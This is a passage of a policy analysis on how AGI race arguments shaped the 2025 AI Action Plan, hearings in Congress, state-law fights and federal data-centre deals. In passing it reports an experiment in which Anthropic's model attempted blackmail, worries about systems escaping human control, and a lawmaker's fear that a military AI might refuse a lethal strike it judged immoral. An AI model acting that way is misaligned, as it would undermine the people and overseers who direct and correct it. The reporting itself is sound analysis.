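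A few passages would suit someone who expected AGI. The plan called for research into "new and transformative paradigms" in AI, secure data centres for the armed forces and intelligence agencies, and intelligence on foreign frontier projects. It also called for agreements giving the Pentagon priority access to computing power, but only in a national emergency such as a major war, when it would use the computers to fight the war. The commission's 2024 proposal, by contrast, would have put a government AGI programme ahead of other customers in peacetime.

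Trump also signed an order that day on faster permits for data centres, which companies needed whichever race they thought they were in.

### The safety measures that stayed

The AI Action Plan kept a good deal of AI safety despite Vance's speech. It says that the inner workings of frontier systems are "poorly understood" and that experts often can't explain why a model produced a particular output. It recommends that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, start a programme on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control (keeping a system within limits), and robustness against people who try to trick it.

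The plan said that solving these problems would let the armed forces use AI to its "fullest potential", because a commander can't rely on an unpredictable system when lives are at stake. Biden's 2023 order had named a model evading human control as a danger in its own right. Researchers who fear loss of control could do much of the work they want under either justification, but they would probably disagree with the Pentagon about when to stop. The Pentagon's aim is met once a system is reliable enough to use, but those researchers may think a more capable system needs more work before anyone switches it on.

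The third pillar of the AI Action Plan covers biosecurity and the testing of frontier models for national security risks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would test the models with the companies, focusing on cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The plan also proposes that institutions with federal research money buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers who screen orders and customers. These sections are closer to Biden's memorandum than the politics of early 2025 would suggest.

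The center also got the more political job of checking Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and censorship. CSET linked this measure to the models' growing popularity. Anthropic welcomed the safety testing but still wanted strict export controls and rules requiring developers to be open about how they build AI. The Transformer newsletter's *What AI companies want from Trump* had called the company's original safety requests "nothing particularly stringent", which may be one reason the White House could accept many of them.

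### What Sacks and Krishnan said about AGI

Crowdfund Insider's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025) reported that Sacks, announcing the plan, said the United States "must win the AI race" to remain the leading economic and military power. Within three weeks, he was arguing that AGI was not imminent.

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and many people found it less impressive than they had expected. In response, Sacks wrote on X that people who predicted a rapid take-off had expected the leading model to improve itself and leave the others far behind. Instead, he argued, the top models had similar test scores and kept overtaking one another. Sriram Krishnan, his colleague at the White House, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction and thought events had effectively disproved it.

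Sacks identified the right mechanism in the theory, but his evidence was weaker than he made it sound. In an intelligence explosion, the gap between companies opens only after AI has taken over much of AI research. Until then, a six-month lag makes little difference, so both believers and sceptics should have expected close competition in the summer of 2025. He was also judging from a few months of releases, so any conclusion about whether AGI was imminent needed checking against the next ones. Sacks and Krishnan also had a political reason to prefer their reading, because fear of AGI was a common argument for the regulation they opposed.

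Still, their statements are good evidence of what the plan meant. Sacks had signed its introduction, and it is hard to believe that he meant AGI in July and then denied in August that it was close. He and Krishnan also measured victory by America's share of the world market, which fits the plan's phrase "the largest AI ecosystem" almost exactly.

Market share would be a poor measure for a race to AGI. In Sacks's example, American technology makes up 80 percent of the world's computing power. If training AGI took 5 percent of the total (an invented figure), a rival with the other 20 percent could run four such projects at once. The rival could then reach AGI first even though America had won by Sacks's standard.

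### Is dominance a decisive advantage by another name?

The case that the plan means a race to AGI begins with its opening sentence, from Trump, who called it a national security imperative "to achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". That sounds much like Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage. Trump added that breakthroughs could "reshape the global balance of power", the same phrase the commission had used in 2024. At the launch, Rubio called winning "non-negotiable" and said that America must remain "the dominant force" in AI, according to the White House (2025).

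Some readers described an even stronger claim. Computer Weekly's *US seeks 'unquestioned' AI dominance* wrote of a race for "unchallengeable and unquestionable worldwide dominance". Trump had written "unchallenged", which means that nobody is contesting America's position, whereas "unchallengeable" means that nobody could, which is Bostrom's idea. On the legal site Lawfare, *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (Ford, 2025) summed up the goal as "supremacy in the race with China", naming the rival that the introduction leaves out. The Hill found that outside observers generally thought the administration was not overstating the race or what was at stake, and quoted one who called it "an AI arms race".

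Trump's sentence, however, is about several technologies, not just AI. The AI Action Plan omits some words from the quotation just after "artificial intelligence", and he then refers to "these fields" and "these technologies". He also wanted America to both achieve and maintain dominance. In the theory of a decisive advantage, the winner's lead grows until rivals can no longer resist, so maintaining it should be easy.

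This administration also uses the word "dominance" often, and it need not mean ruling the world. The plan itself mentions Trump's National Energy Dominance Council, and producing the most oil and gas would not give America that kind of power.

A more practical argument for treating the two ideas as the same holds for regulation but not for sharing technology. If officials believe that losing would be intolerable, they will want to move fast and will distrust any rule that slows American companies, whether they expect AGI or just a larger market share for China. Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio did use the race as a reason to remove regulations. But someone who expects a decisive advantage has every reason to hide the best models and keep the best chips at home, while the AI Action Plan promotes the use of American models and the sale of American chips abroad.

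The AI Action Plan has much of the ambition that goes with seeking a decisive advantage, but it lacks the mechanism. It calls for America to lead in every part of the AI industry, with military benefits to follow. Its account of winning doesn't claim that being first to some new kind of machine would decide the race.

Trump came a little closer to that claim in December 2025. His order against state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), said that leadership in AI would promote American "dominance across many domains". The order treated AI as a way to dominate in other areas, whereas in January the goal had been dominance in AI itself.

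## How did members of Congress take up the idea, and what did they do with it?

Senators heard about AGI two years before Trump's officials wrote the AI Action Plan, and at first they mostly heard it described as a danger. In May 2023 a Senate Judiciary subcommittee questioned Sam Altman of OpenAI, Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, a psychologist who has long doubted that AGI is close. Altman suggested that a new federal agency license the most powerful models. Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley, its senior Republican, later proposed similar rules.

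In July the same subcommittee heard Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Bengio thought human-level AI might arrive within a few years but could also take two decades. Amodei thought that within two or three years AI could help people make biological weapons, and that later it might become dangerous in its own right. He also asked the senators to protect the supply of advanced chips so that America kept its lead, but nobody on the panel recommended racing to AGI.

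Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, also held nine closed-door "AI Insight Forums" for senators, according to Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*. In her statement for the forum on doomsday scenarios, Hodan Omaar of the technology think tank ITIF wrote that most such scenarios stem from what one investor had called "God-like AI", meaning AGI or superintelligence. The witnesses' statements are public, but without a transcript we can't tell which arguments the senators took seriously.

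In May 2024 the four senators who ran the forums, calling themselves the Senate AI Working Group, published a 31-page roadmap of ideas they thought both parties could support. They noted that people disagreed about what AGI was and how to tell when it had arrived. They asked Senate committees to define it with the help of experts, assess how likely it was and how serious its risks would be, and base a policy on the answers. They also encouraged legislation to help intelligence agencies keep monitoring adversaries' work on AI, including AGI. Six months later the US-China commission, which had not answered any of the senators' questions about AGI, asked Congress to fund a race to build it.

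### Two hearings about winning

On 8 May 2025 Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, held a hearing titled "Winning the AI Race". Altman of OpenAI testified alongside executives from Microsoft, the chip designer AMD and CoreWeave, which rents out computing power. All four companies sell AI or the hardware behind it. Altman now thought it would be disastrous to make companies get government approval before releasing a model. Brad Smith of Microsoft described a race for AI leadership, in which the winner would be the country whose technology the rest of the world adopted most widely.

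The hearing held by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party on 25 June 2025 is better evidence of what members themselves thought. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* treated it as a turning point. Of the 14 members who spoke in the committee's published transcript, nine described the contest with China as a race, but only four mentioned AGI or superintelligence. Only one member, the New York Democrat Ritchie Torres, said that being first would decide the outcome.

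Torres wanted the government to pursue AI with the urgency of the Manhattan Project. He said the first country to reach superintelligence would "likely emerge as the superpower of the 21st century" and set the rules for everyone else. When he asked Jack Clark of Anthropic about the comparison, Clark thought it was partly wrong, because private companies had built the most advanced AI. But he agreed that the most important resources, energy and computing power, should be in the United States.

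Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, showed a clip from "The Matrix" and said, without offering evidence, that China was making "an all-out push to dominate AGI". He also cited a Huawei system for recognising Uyghurs, a robot dog with a machine gun, and DeepSeek, which stores its users' data in China. These are good reasons to worry about China's use of AI, but they have little to do with AGI.

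Thomas Mahnken, a defence scholar on the panel, described China as a "fast follower" that improves on other countries' inventions. A fast follower can do very well in a race for market share, but it would lose a race to AGI unless it could steal the winning system or catch up before the leader pulled away.

Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, came closest of any member to the theory behind the AGI race, although he never said "AGI". He asked what would happen when AI could do its own research and development. Mark Beall, the former Pentagon official who had distinguished between the two races, answered that danger begins once an AGI-level system can build its successors. Moran agreed that this was a critical red line. Clark said that nobody would want the next model to be designed by one that occasionally tries blackmail. He was referring to an experiment in which Anthropic's own model had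 tried it.

Members then cited the race to argue for policies they already wanted. John Moolenaar, the chairman, had a bill to track the location of advanced chips. Krishnamoorthi opposed cuts to science funding and the deportation of researchers, and Torres defended tax credits for clean energy. Shontel Brown of Ohio wanted more apprenticeships. People can support all of these policies without expecting AGI, though some of them may well help America compete.

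The sharpest disagreement was about safety. Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, thought safety and speed were in conflict and asked how much safety might reduce speed. Clark saw no trade-off so far and compared AI to cars, whose manufacturers had expanded the market by adding seat belts and airbags. Mahnken thought putting too much weight on safety could "absolutely" slow America down, and he suspected nobody in China was having a similar conversation.

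Clark's comparison works best for risks that customers can see. A driver benefits from his own seat belt and will pay for it. If an AI system escaped human control, most of the people it harmed would not be its customers, so competition for customers would do less to make it safe.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI risk, complained in *Congress Asks Better Questions* that Clark said many helpful things but kept pulling back from the most alarming ones. When Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked whether the blackmail experiment should worry him, Clark said it shouldn't, because AI companies do this research and publish it. Mowshowitz has a point, since publishing such research is useful but doesn't fix the problems it finds.

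### The hearings of 2026

Committee leaders still talked about winning in 2026, as in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's January hearing on the "AI arms race". But when officials and members discussed details, they often talked about narrower problems.

In May, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, told a Senate Armed Services subcommittee that China was "distilling" American models, or cheaply copying what they can do. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War* reports that he feared the copies would lack safeguards against use in cyberattacks or biological weapons. He put America's lead at six to 12 months and said a recent government evaluation showed it growing by a few months. He hoped to extend the lead by staying ahead in chips, power, innovation and investment.

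*Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, an account of a House roundtable that April, shows how widely members' worries ranged. One Democrat feared that federal workers were putting sensitive data into chatbots. A Republican asked about pornographic images made with someone's likeness, and another worried that a military AI system might refuse to allow a lethal strike because it judged the strike immoral.

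### How many members take AGI seriously?

*What Washington Says About AGI* tried to estimate how many members of Congress took AGI seriously. It used Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, to search the web for each member's statements on AI. A second model, GPT-4o, then scored the statements for belief in AGI, fear of human extinction and concern about China. The paper concluded that "roughly 20" of the 535 members of the House and Senate took AGI seriously. The search found no substantial quotations about AI for 151 members.

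The published list has 21 names from both parties. The author describes seven as mainly concerned with China or winning, and the other 14 as at least somewhat worried about safety or other harms. So even among the few members who appear to believe in AGI, most don't see it only as a race against China.

These numbers are rough because the author checked the quotations on the list but only some of the scores, which the author warned were noisy. Some of the quotations are also weak evidence. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, is on the list for calling AI one of the century's most consequential technologies, but someone who had never heard of AGI could say that. The quotation from Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, is much stronger evidence. He said that the finish line in the AI race was less clear than in the race to the moon, but might be AGI.

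### What Congress wrote into defence law

Congress's most direct response to AGI, in the defense law of December 2025, commits Congress to very little. The law put the deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in charge of the Pentagon's new committee on AGI, the AI Futures Steering Committee. Congress passed on to the committee questions similar to those the Senate's working group had put to Congress 19 months earlier.

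It is still reasonable to investigate whether China is racing to AGI, because nobody has established that it is. If the committee finds that it is, Congress will have a better basis for a large programme than the US-China commission gave it. A finding that China is not racing would let Congress avoid that expense.

The defence bill for fiscal 2027 has met more opposition. The House passed its version on 22 July 2026 by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. A week earlier, Senate Democrats had blocked debate on the Senate's version over the war with Iran and the size of the budget. The main AI provision MeriTalk describes in the House bill is a programme for reporting and fixing failures in the Pentagon's own AI systems, a more immediate concern than AGI. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, judged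 the House version friendlier to industry and the Senate's more rigid.

In mid-October, Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) was still comparing the House's bill with one that only the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved. That month, the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, asked Congress in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) to use the defense bill to protect safety, ethics and the Pentagon's legal obligations.

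### The race as a case against state laws

Members relied on the race more heavily when they argued over state AI laws. On 22 May 2025, two weeks after Cruz's hearing, the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Supporters warned that without this moratorium, the United States would lose the AI arms race to China (Abiri 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*). Cruz tried to keep a version of it in the Senate's bill, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

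The argument for the moratorium was that companies would lose time complying with dozens of different state laws. At the China committee's hearing, a few days before the Senate vote, Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, asked all three witnesses about it. They all wanted America to beat China, but none endorsed the moratorium outright. Mahnken wanted more details. Beall agreed that thousands of state bills would slow companies down, but thought federal safeguards should ideally replace them. Clark also preferred a federal law, and said that without one, states should remain free to act.

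Clark's forecast weakens the argument that a race to AGI justified the moratorium. He expected "truly transformative technology" by the end of 2026. If he was right, a ten-year moratorium, lasting until 2035, would have kept states from enforcing their rules before AGI arrived and for most of a decade afterward. Congress was not offering a federal safety law to replace them. The moratorium makes more sense for someone who expects AI to remain an ordinary, if very important, industry.

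Trump then tried to limit state AI rules without Congress. In December 2025, he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over "onerous and excessive" AI rules, according to Common Dreams' *'What Oligarchy Looks Like'* (2026). A president can't strike down a state law, so the task force has to persuade a court that the law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. This is harder when Congress has passed no general AI law.

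### Would safety rules lose the race?

Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, calls the thinking behind such measures the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that every extra month of speed does more for national security than removing any risk through oversight would. He accepts that AI raises security problems but argues that getting rid of oversight makes them worse.

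Abiri doubts that speed gives a lasting lead. He cites 2025 figures in which the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. Michael's May 2026 estimate suggests that the gap does not always shrink, but it implies that China will reach today's American level within about a year.

This is a good answer to someone who wants lasting leadership, but a weaker one to someone who expects an intelligence explosion, because on that view a brief lead at the right moment may be enough. Abiri's better argument against that view is that a country that drops its safeguards to build AGI first may end up with a system it cannot control.

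He also thinks good rules can help companies, because clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment. He says environmental standards created Tesla and the Chinese carmaker BYD. But he acknowledges that much of the research on regulation and innovation is about the environment. AI may be different, because an AI company can lose its lead in a few weeks, while a car model stays on sale for years.

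People who fear that rules will slow American firms also have a practical argument. *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026), from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that state legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in the last two sessions. It argues that a safety law passed in Colorado or California could become a national rule in practice, because it would change how companies develop models for everyone. This is a good reason to have a single federal standard, though less clearly a reason to have no standard.

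Both sides would do better to say how much delay they have in mind. In a hypothetical case, a rule that slowed American developers by 5 percent for a year would take about 18 days off a lead that Michael put at six to 12 months. That delay might be worth accepting to prevent a catastrophe, but not for useless paperwork. Beall added that the two countries' relative speed is what matters, so America could accept some delay at home and keep its lead if it also slowed China down.

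Abiri's title refers to what happens when both governments reason this way. As in the prisoner's dilemma, each removes safeguards because it expects the other to do so, and both become less safe.

### Bills to test, pause or ban

Other members drew the opposite conclusion from the prospect of AGI. In September 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in an Energy Department testing programme before release and fine those that did not comply at least $1 million a day. The tests would look for loss of control as well as misuse by adversaries. The bill would go considerably further than Biden's 2024 memorandum, which had asked companies to volunteer for tests. Krishnamoorthi was also working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI to follow human values and the laws that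 apply to people.

Senator Bernie Sanders went furthest. On 3 September 2026 he announced legislation to permanently ban superintelligence and renewed his demand for a pause in advanced AI development. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described him as the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. On the day of his announcement, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model might be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. Sanders is concerned about more than loss of control. In *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, he also asks how people will live if AI takes their jobs and whether it will give more power to the rich men who own it.

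An American ban would not bind a Chinese laboratory. In the prisoner's dilemma, a one-sided ban makes sense only if a race between the two countries is so dangerous that letting the rival race alone would be better. Even then, the rival might lose control of its own system and harm everyone. Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, had asked at the June 2025 hearing what would happen if China or Russia lost control of an advanced system. That risk is a strong reason to want an agreement with China as well as a law at home.

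According to Common Dreams, Samuel Marks of Anthropic said that developers who think their technology could cause human extinction keep working on it partly because they believe they are racing less responsible rivals.

Jacob Coxon, another Anthropic researcher, resigned in September 2026, warning that the race to build self-improving AI could end in human extinction. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that his resignation prompted talks on a bipartisan safety bill between Cruz, the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and John Thune, the Republican majority leader. A year earlier, Cruz had been trying to stop states from regulating AI. People close to the talks thought the bill was the only realistic chance to pass AI safety legislation before the midterm elections.

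### What the midterms changed

Democrats won both the House and the Senate in November 2026 (AP, *Democrats win the US House and Senate*). AI companies and their critics had both spent heavily on the election. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by Marc Andreessen and Brockman, wanted a single national AI framework that would help win the race against China, according to its spokesman (Los Angeles Times, *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates*, 2026). Public First, which received money from Anthropic, supported candidates who favoured stricter rules.

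Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won, with two races still undecided. Public First spent more than $63 million, and ten of its 17 candidates won, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). Leading the Future's record looks better than it is because many of its candidates were in safe seats. Public First's winners included Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who had written two of the most sweeping state AI laws, the kind the moratorium would have blocked.

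The result was not a vote on AI. The Cato Institute cites an October poll in which fewer than 1 percent of the electorate considered AI and data centres the most important issue in their vote for Congress, although two-thirds of voters told NBC's exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good.

The clearest change is that Democrats will run the committees from January 2027, which will let them choose the hearings and demand documents from AI companies. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Senator Ed Markey joked that the companies would have to plant new forests for all the subpoenas.

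Passing laws will be much harder. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Democrats had 54 seats the morning after the election with two still undecided, according to Boston 25 News' *Election 2026* (2026). They would need at least four Republicans, and Trump has promised to use his veto.

Democratic control will not necessarily end talk of a race. Three of the four members who brought up AGI or superintelligence at the China committee's 2025 hearing were Democrats, including Torres, who made the strongest claim about what the winner would gain. The new committee chairs will also have the Pentagon committee's report on AGI, which is due at the end of January.

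## How did race arguments shape federal support for data centres and power?

Congress never funded the crash programme for AGI that its own commission had asked for. A president can still do a lot for AI companies without new money, because the federal government owns a lot of land and issues many of the permits builders need. Biden and Trump both used these powers to help data centres, and both talked about racing or leading, though they rarely meant a race to AGI.

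### Biden's federal sites

On 14 January 2025, six days before leaving office, Biden signed Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). His memorandum of the previous October did not contain the word "race", but in the order he wrote that competitors were "racing to take the lead in AI development and adoption". Adoption belongs to the race for AI leadership, but the rest of the order is closer to a race to AGI because Biden built it around training the most advanced models.

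He told the secretaries of defense and energy to look for at least three sites each that they could lease to companies for "frontier AI data centers", meaning data centers that could produce frontier models. Bidders had to describe the frontier training they planned to do there. The target was to start building by January 2026 and reach full capacity by the end of 2027.

Biden offered land and help with permits, but no money. A company would pay market value for its lease, and it would also pay for power lines, environmental reviews and eventually dismantling the data centre. In addition, it would have to

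- buy enough new clean power to match its electricity use hour by hour;
- protect its model weights and report who its investors were;
- sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute on research and testing;
- let national security agencies use its models at market rates or better.

The conditions on weights and investors fit the view that America could lose its lead if a model were stolen. The condition on clean power had a different purpose, since an official who cared only about speed would probably have let companies burn gas. In the White House's *Statement by President Biden on the Executive Order on Advancing U.S. Leadership* (2025), Biden talked about leading the world in clean energy without new costs for American families.

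Trump revoked the order six months later, before any company had built a data centre under it. His officials kept the idea of leasing federal land.

### Stargate

On 21 January, his second day in office, Trump announced Stargate at the White House with Sam Altman of OpenAI, Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investment group SoftBank and Larry Ellison of Oracle. Stargate was a company that intended to spend $500 billion over four years on data centres for OpenAI, starting with $100 billion immediately. OpenAI wrote in *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) that the project would secure American leadership in AI, create hundreds of thousands of jobs, support re-industrialisation and help protect national security.

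Altman brought up AGI, telling Trump that the companies needed him for "AGI to get built here", according to KSL's *Trump announces private-sector $500B investment in AI infrastructure*, a Reuters report. Trump described the stakes more modestly. He wanted to keep the data centres in the country and said that "China is a competitor", Scientific American reported.

Stargate came with no federal money or new legal powers, though Trump promised to use emergency declarations to help the companies produce electricity. Son said they would not have gone ahead if Trump had lost the election. But Ellison said at the same event that the first data centres were already under construction in Texas, and a technology news site had reported in March 2024 that OpenAI and Microsoft were planning a $100 billion project that included a supercomputer called Stargate. The Christian Science Monitor's *What is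 Stargate, the $500 billion Trump-supported AI investment project?* pointed out that all three executives still credited Trump, but their thanks are poor evidence that his support made the difference.

### Faster permits and a list of sites

Trump's main legal measure was Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), which he signed on the day he launched the AI Action Plan. The reason he gave was industrial, to "vault the United States further into the lead" in important manufacturing processes and technologies. The order does not mention AGI, China or a race.

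It also drops Biden's focus on frontier training. A data centre can qualify if it adds more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand for AI, whether it trains new models or runs finished ones for customers. Power lines, gas turbines and chip factories can qualify too.

Much of the order is about avoiding or shortening environmental reviews. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the effects of their major actions. Trump told agencies to presume that a loan or grant for less than half of a project's cost does not give the government substantial control over it, so the money alone should not trigger a review. Under this presumption, a $10 billion data centre could take $4.9 billion in federal loans without triggering a review, though it might still need one for another reason, such as a permit.

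Trump also told the Commerce Department to start a programme of financial support. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) mentions loans, grants and tax incentives first, but the order gives no amount and depends on funding from Congress. That day Trump said American policy would be to do "whatever it takes" to lead the world in AI, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Trump AI Orders Call for Speed in Building Infrastructure*.

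In the same order, Trump revoked Executive Order 14141, including its rules on clean power, model weights and testing. People who believed in a race to AGI had reason to regret losing the rules on weights, though officials could still write such conditions into individual leases.

The Energy Department had already begun offering land, listing 16 federal sites for possible data centres in April 2025. That month Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race the next Manhattan Project. The department later chose four of the sites to go first, including the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, according to MeriTalk's *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center Project*. Wright's comparison had some historical basis, since several of these sites once made material for nuclear weapons. But Wright was inviting companies to build their own data centres, whereas the wartime government decided what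 to build and owned the result.

### The Genesis Mission

Trump made the Manhattan Project comparison official on 24 November 2025 in Executive Order 14363, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025). He wrote that America was "in a race for global technology dominance" in developing AI and needed an effort comparable to the Manhattan Project "in urgency and ambition". The order does not mention AGI.

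The Genesis Mission is a programme to use AI in science. Trump told the Energy Department to connect its supercomputers, cloud services and scientific data in one platform. Researchers would use the platform to train models for particular sciences and build AI agents that test hypotheses and automate parts of research. The department also had to find laboratories where AI could direct robots in experiments. In *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025), the department said the aim was to double the productivity and impact of American science.

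Wright had 60 days to name at least 20 problems for the programme, in fields such as nuclear fusion, biotechnology and chips. He had 270 days, until August 2026, to try to show the platform working on one of them. A fusion model would do little to help anyone build AGI, but better chips would help, as would any general progress in automating research. The programme therefore has some connection to a race to AGI, though the order does not ask anyone to automate AI research, the step that matters most in theories of an intelligence explosion.

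The Genesis Mission order doesn't set a budget. Trump ordered the August demonstration "subject to available appropriations", so the Department of Energy had to use whatever Congress gave it. McKenzie (2025) reported in *Trump Administration Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Boost Science through AI* that officials compared the mission's scale to that of the Manhattan Project and Apollo. The order's text supports the comparison only for urgency and ambition.

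### Data centres on old uranium land

The largest federal deals came in 2026. In March the Energy Department announced a 10-gigawatt data centre at Portsmouth, a former uranium enrichment plant in southern Ohio. By the utility industry's usual rule of thumb, that much power could supply about 7.5 million homes, more than there are in Ohio. SB Energy, a SoftBank company, would also develop 9.2 gigawatts of gas-fired power. Wright said the project would add power, create jobs and "ensure the United States wins the AI race", according to WTOP News' *Trump officials announce 10-gigawatt data center, gas plants* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick talked about re-industrialising the country.

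The $33.3 billion for the gas plants comes from Japan under a trade agreement with the United States. SB Energy is spending another $4.2 billion on the grid with a local utility, AEP Ohio.

In August, OpenAI leased the campus for 20 years. The site includes private land and cleaned-up land that the Energy Department controls. OpenAI expects the first 800 megawatts in 2028 and the last in 2032, and will start paying for each part when it is ready. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it needed the capacity for "frontier training" and for growing demand for its products, and repeated that its mission was to make AGI benefit everyone.

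Private companies are carrying most of the financial risk. Nvidia is guaranteeing the first 4.25 gigawatts, according to *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026). If OpenAI leaves, no tenant replaces it, and SB Energy has to sell the site at a loss, Nvidia would reportedly cover up to $105 billion of that loss.

Two more sites followed in July, before OpenAI had signed its lease. At Savannah River, federal officials chose the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease for a one-gigawatt data centre with its own power, first from gas and later from nuclear reactors. They emphasised that the selection was not yet a final award.

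The other is at Paducah, Kentucky, where the investment firm Brookfield plans a 1.8-gigawatt campus on another old uranium site. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) puts the private investment at more than $100 billion and again quotes Wright on winning the AI race, without mentioning AGI or frontier models. WTOP News' *Federal government to turn a Kentucky uranium plant into an AI data* (2026) reported that Brookfield was still looking for customers, so it was not yet clear whether anyone would train a frontier model there.

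The department expects 600 permanent jobs at Paducah, roughly one for every $167 million invested. The 8,000 construction jobs and the tax revenue are better local arguments for the project.

These are the reasons given for the main measures, with any mention of AGI or frontier training.

| Date | Measure | Main reasons given | Federal contribution | AGI or frontier training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
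| 14 Jan 2025 | Executive Order 14141 | Security, leadership, clean energy | Land and permits | Frontier training |
| 21 Jan 2025 | Stargate | Leadership, jobs, security | Publicity and promised help with power | AGI, from Altman |
| 23 Jul 2025 | Executive Order 14318 | Manufacturing and technological dominance | Permits and land; loans and grants possible | Neither |
| 24 Nov 2025 | Genesis Mission | Race for technology dominance; science | Laboratories, computers and data; no set budget | Neither |
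| 29 Jul 2026 | Paducah | Jobs, power prices, "the AI race" | Land | Neither |
| 17 Aug 2026 | OpenAI's lease in Ohio | Company's computing needs, jobs | Part of the land | Both, from OpenAI |

Both mentions of AGI come from OpenAI. Biden wrote about frontier training, and Trump's officials based their arguments on dominance, jobs and energy, even when they compared their work to the atomic bomb.

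### Neighbours and electricity bills

When Trump launched Stargate, the legal site Just Security noted that some communities were already resisting data centres because of the water and electricity they use. That resistance has slowed one of Stargate's own projects, Project Jupiter in New Mexico. The developers planned to use gas turbines and diesel generators, but after residents and environmental groups objected, the developers proposed fuel cells, which also need gas, a pipeline and environmental permits. Oracle has since sent the developers a force majeure notice, a formal claim that events beyond its control may keep a contract from running as agreed. It cited the risk that power and permit problems would delay the project, according to the Vietnamese news site Kiến Thức's *Siêu dự án AI Stargate 500 tỷ USD mắc kẹt*, which relies on other outlets' reports. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate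 New Mexico*, a tracking page last updated in September 2026, lists the site as under construction and projects that it will have the computing power of about 5.1 million Nvidia H100 chips by late 2028.

There is less sign that local opposition has changed plans for federal land. Days before the Portsmouth announcement, a group of rural Ohioans filed a petition for a constitutional ban on very large data centres. Wright and Lutnick visited the site anyway, and OpenAI signed its lease five months later. In Kentucky, a new group, Protect McCracken County, wants an independent study of the effects on a river that supplies drinking water to five million people. State regulators must approve the contract for Paducah's electricity, and Wright can't bypass them by citing a race with China.

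Electricity bills have had more influence on federal policy. At a roundtable on 4 March 2026, Trump told his guests that they would probably rather talk about the war, "but this is very important" (*President Trump Delivers Remarks at an Energy Ratepayer Protection Roundtable*, Senate Democrats, 2026). Amazon, Google and other companies signed his Ratepayer Protection Pledge, agreeing to pay for the power and equipment their data centres need and to negotiate separate rates with utilities and states. MeriTalk's *DOE, Commerce Launch Public-Private Partnership for AI Data Center Energy Buildout* reports that rising energy costs helped prompt the pledge and that the department structured the Ohio project to comply with it.

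Biden had set a similar condition for leases of federal sites 14 months earlier. Trump asked companies to accept it for private sites too, but through a pledge, which is easier to break than a lease. Both presidents wanted AI companies to build quickly, but neither would tell voters they should pay higher electricity bills to beat China.

### What a Manhattan Project costs

The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion in the 1940s, or roughly $35 billion today, given that consumer prices have risen about eighteenfold since 1945. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). At that rate, the four companies would together spend $35 billion in less than three weeks.

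This comparison is a little unfair to the Manhattan Project, because the American economy was much smaller then. Chessen and Martell's estimate allows for that by using the project's share of national output, which would come to about $100 billion a year today. The four companies are spending about seven times as much. (Their figure also includes some buildings abroad and things unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.)

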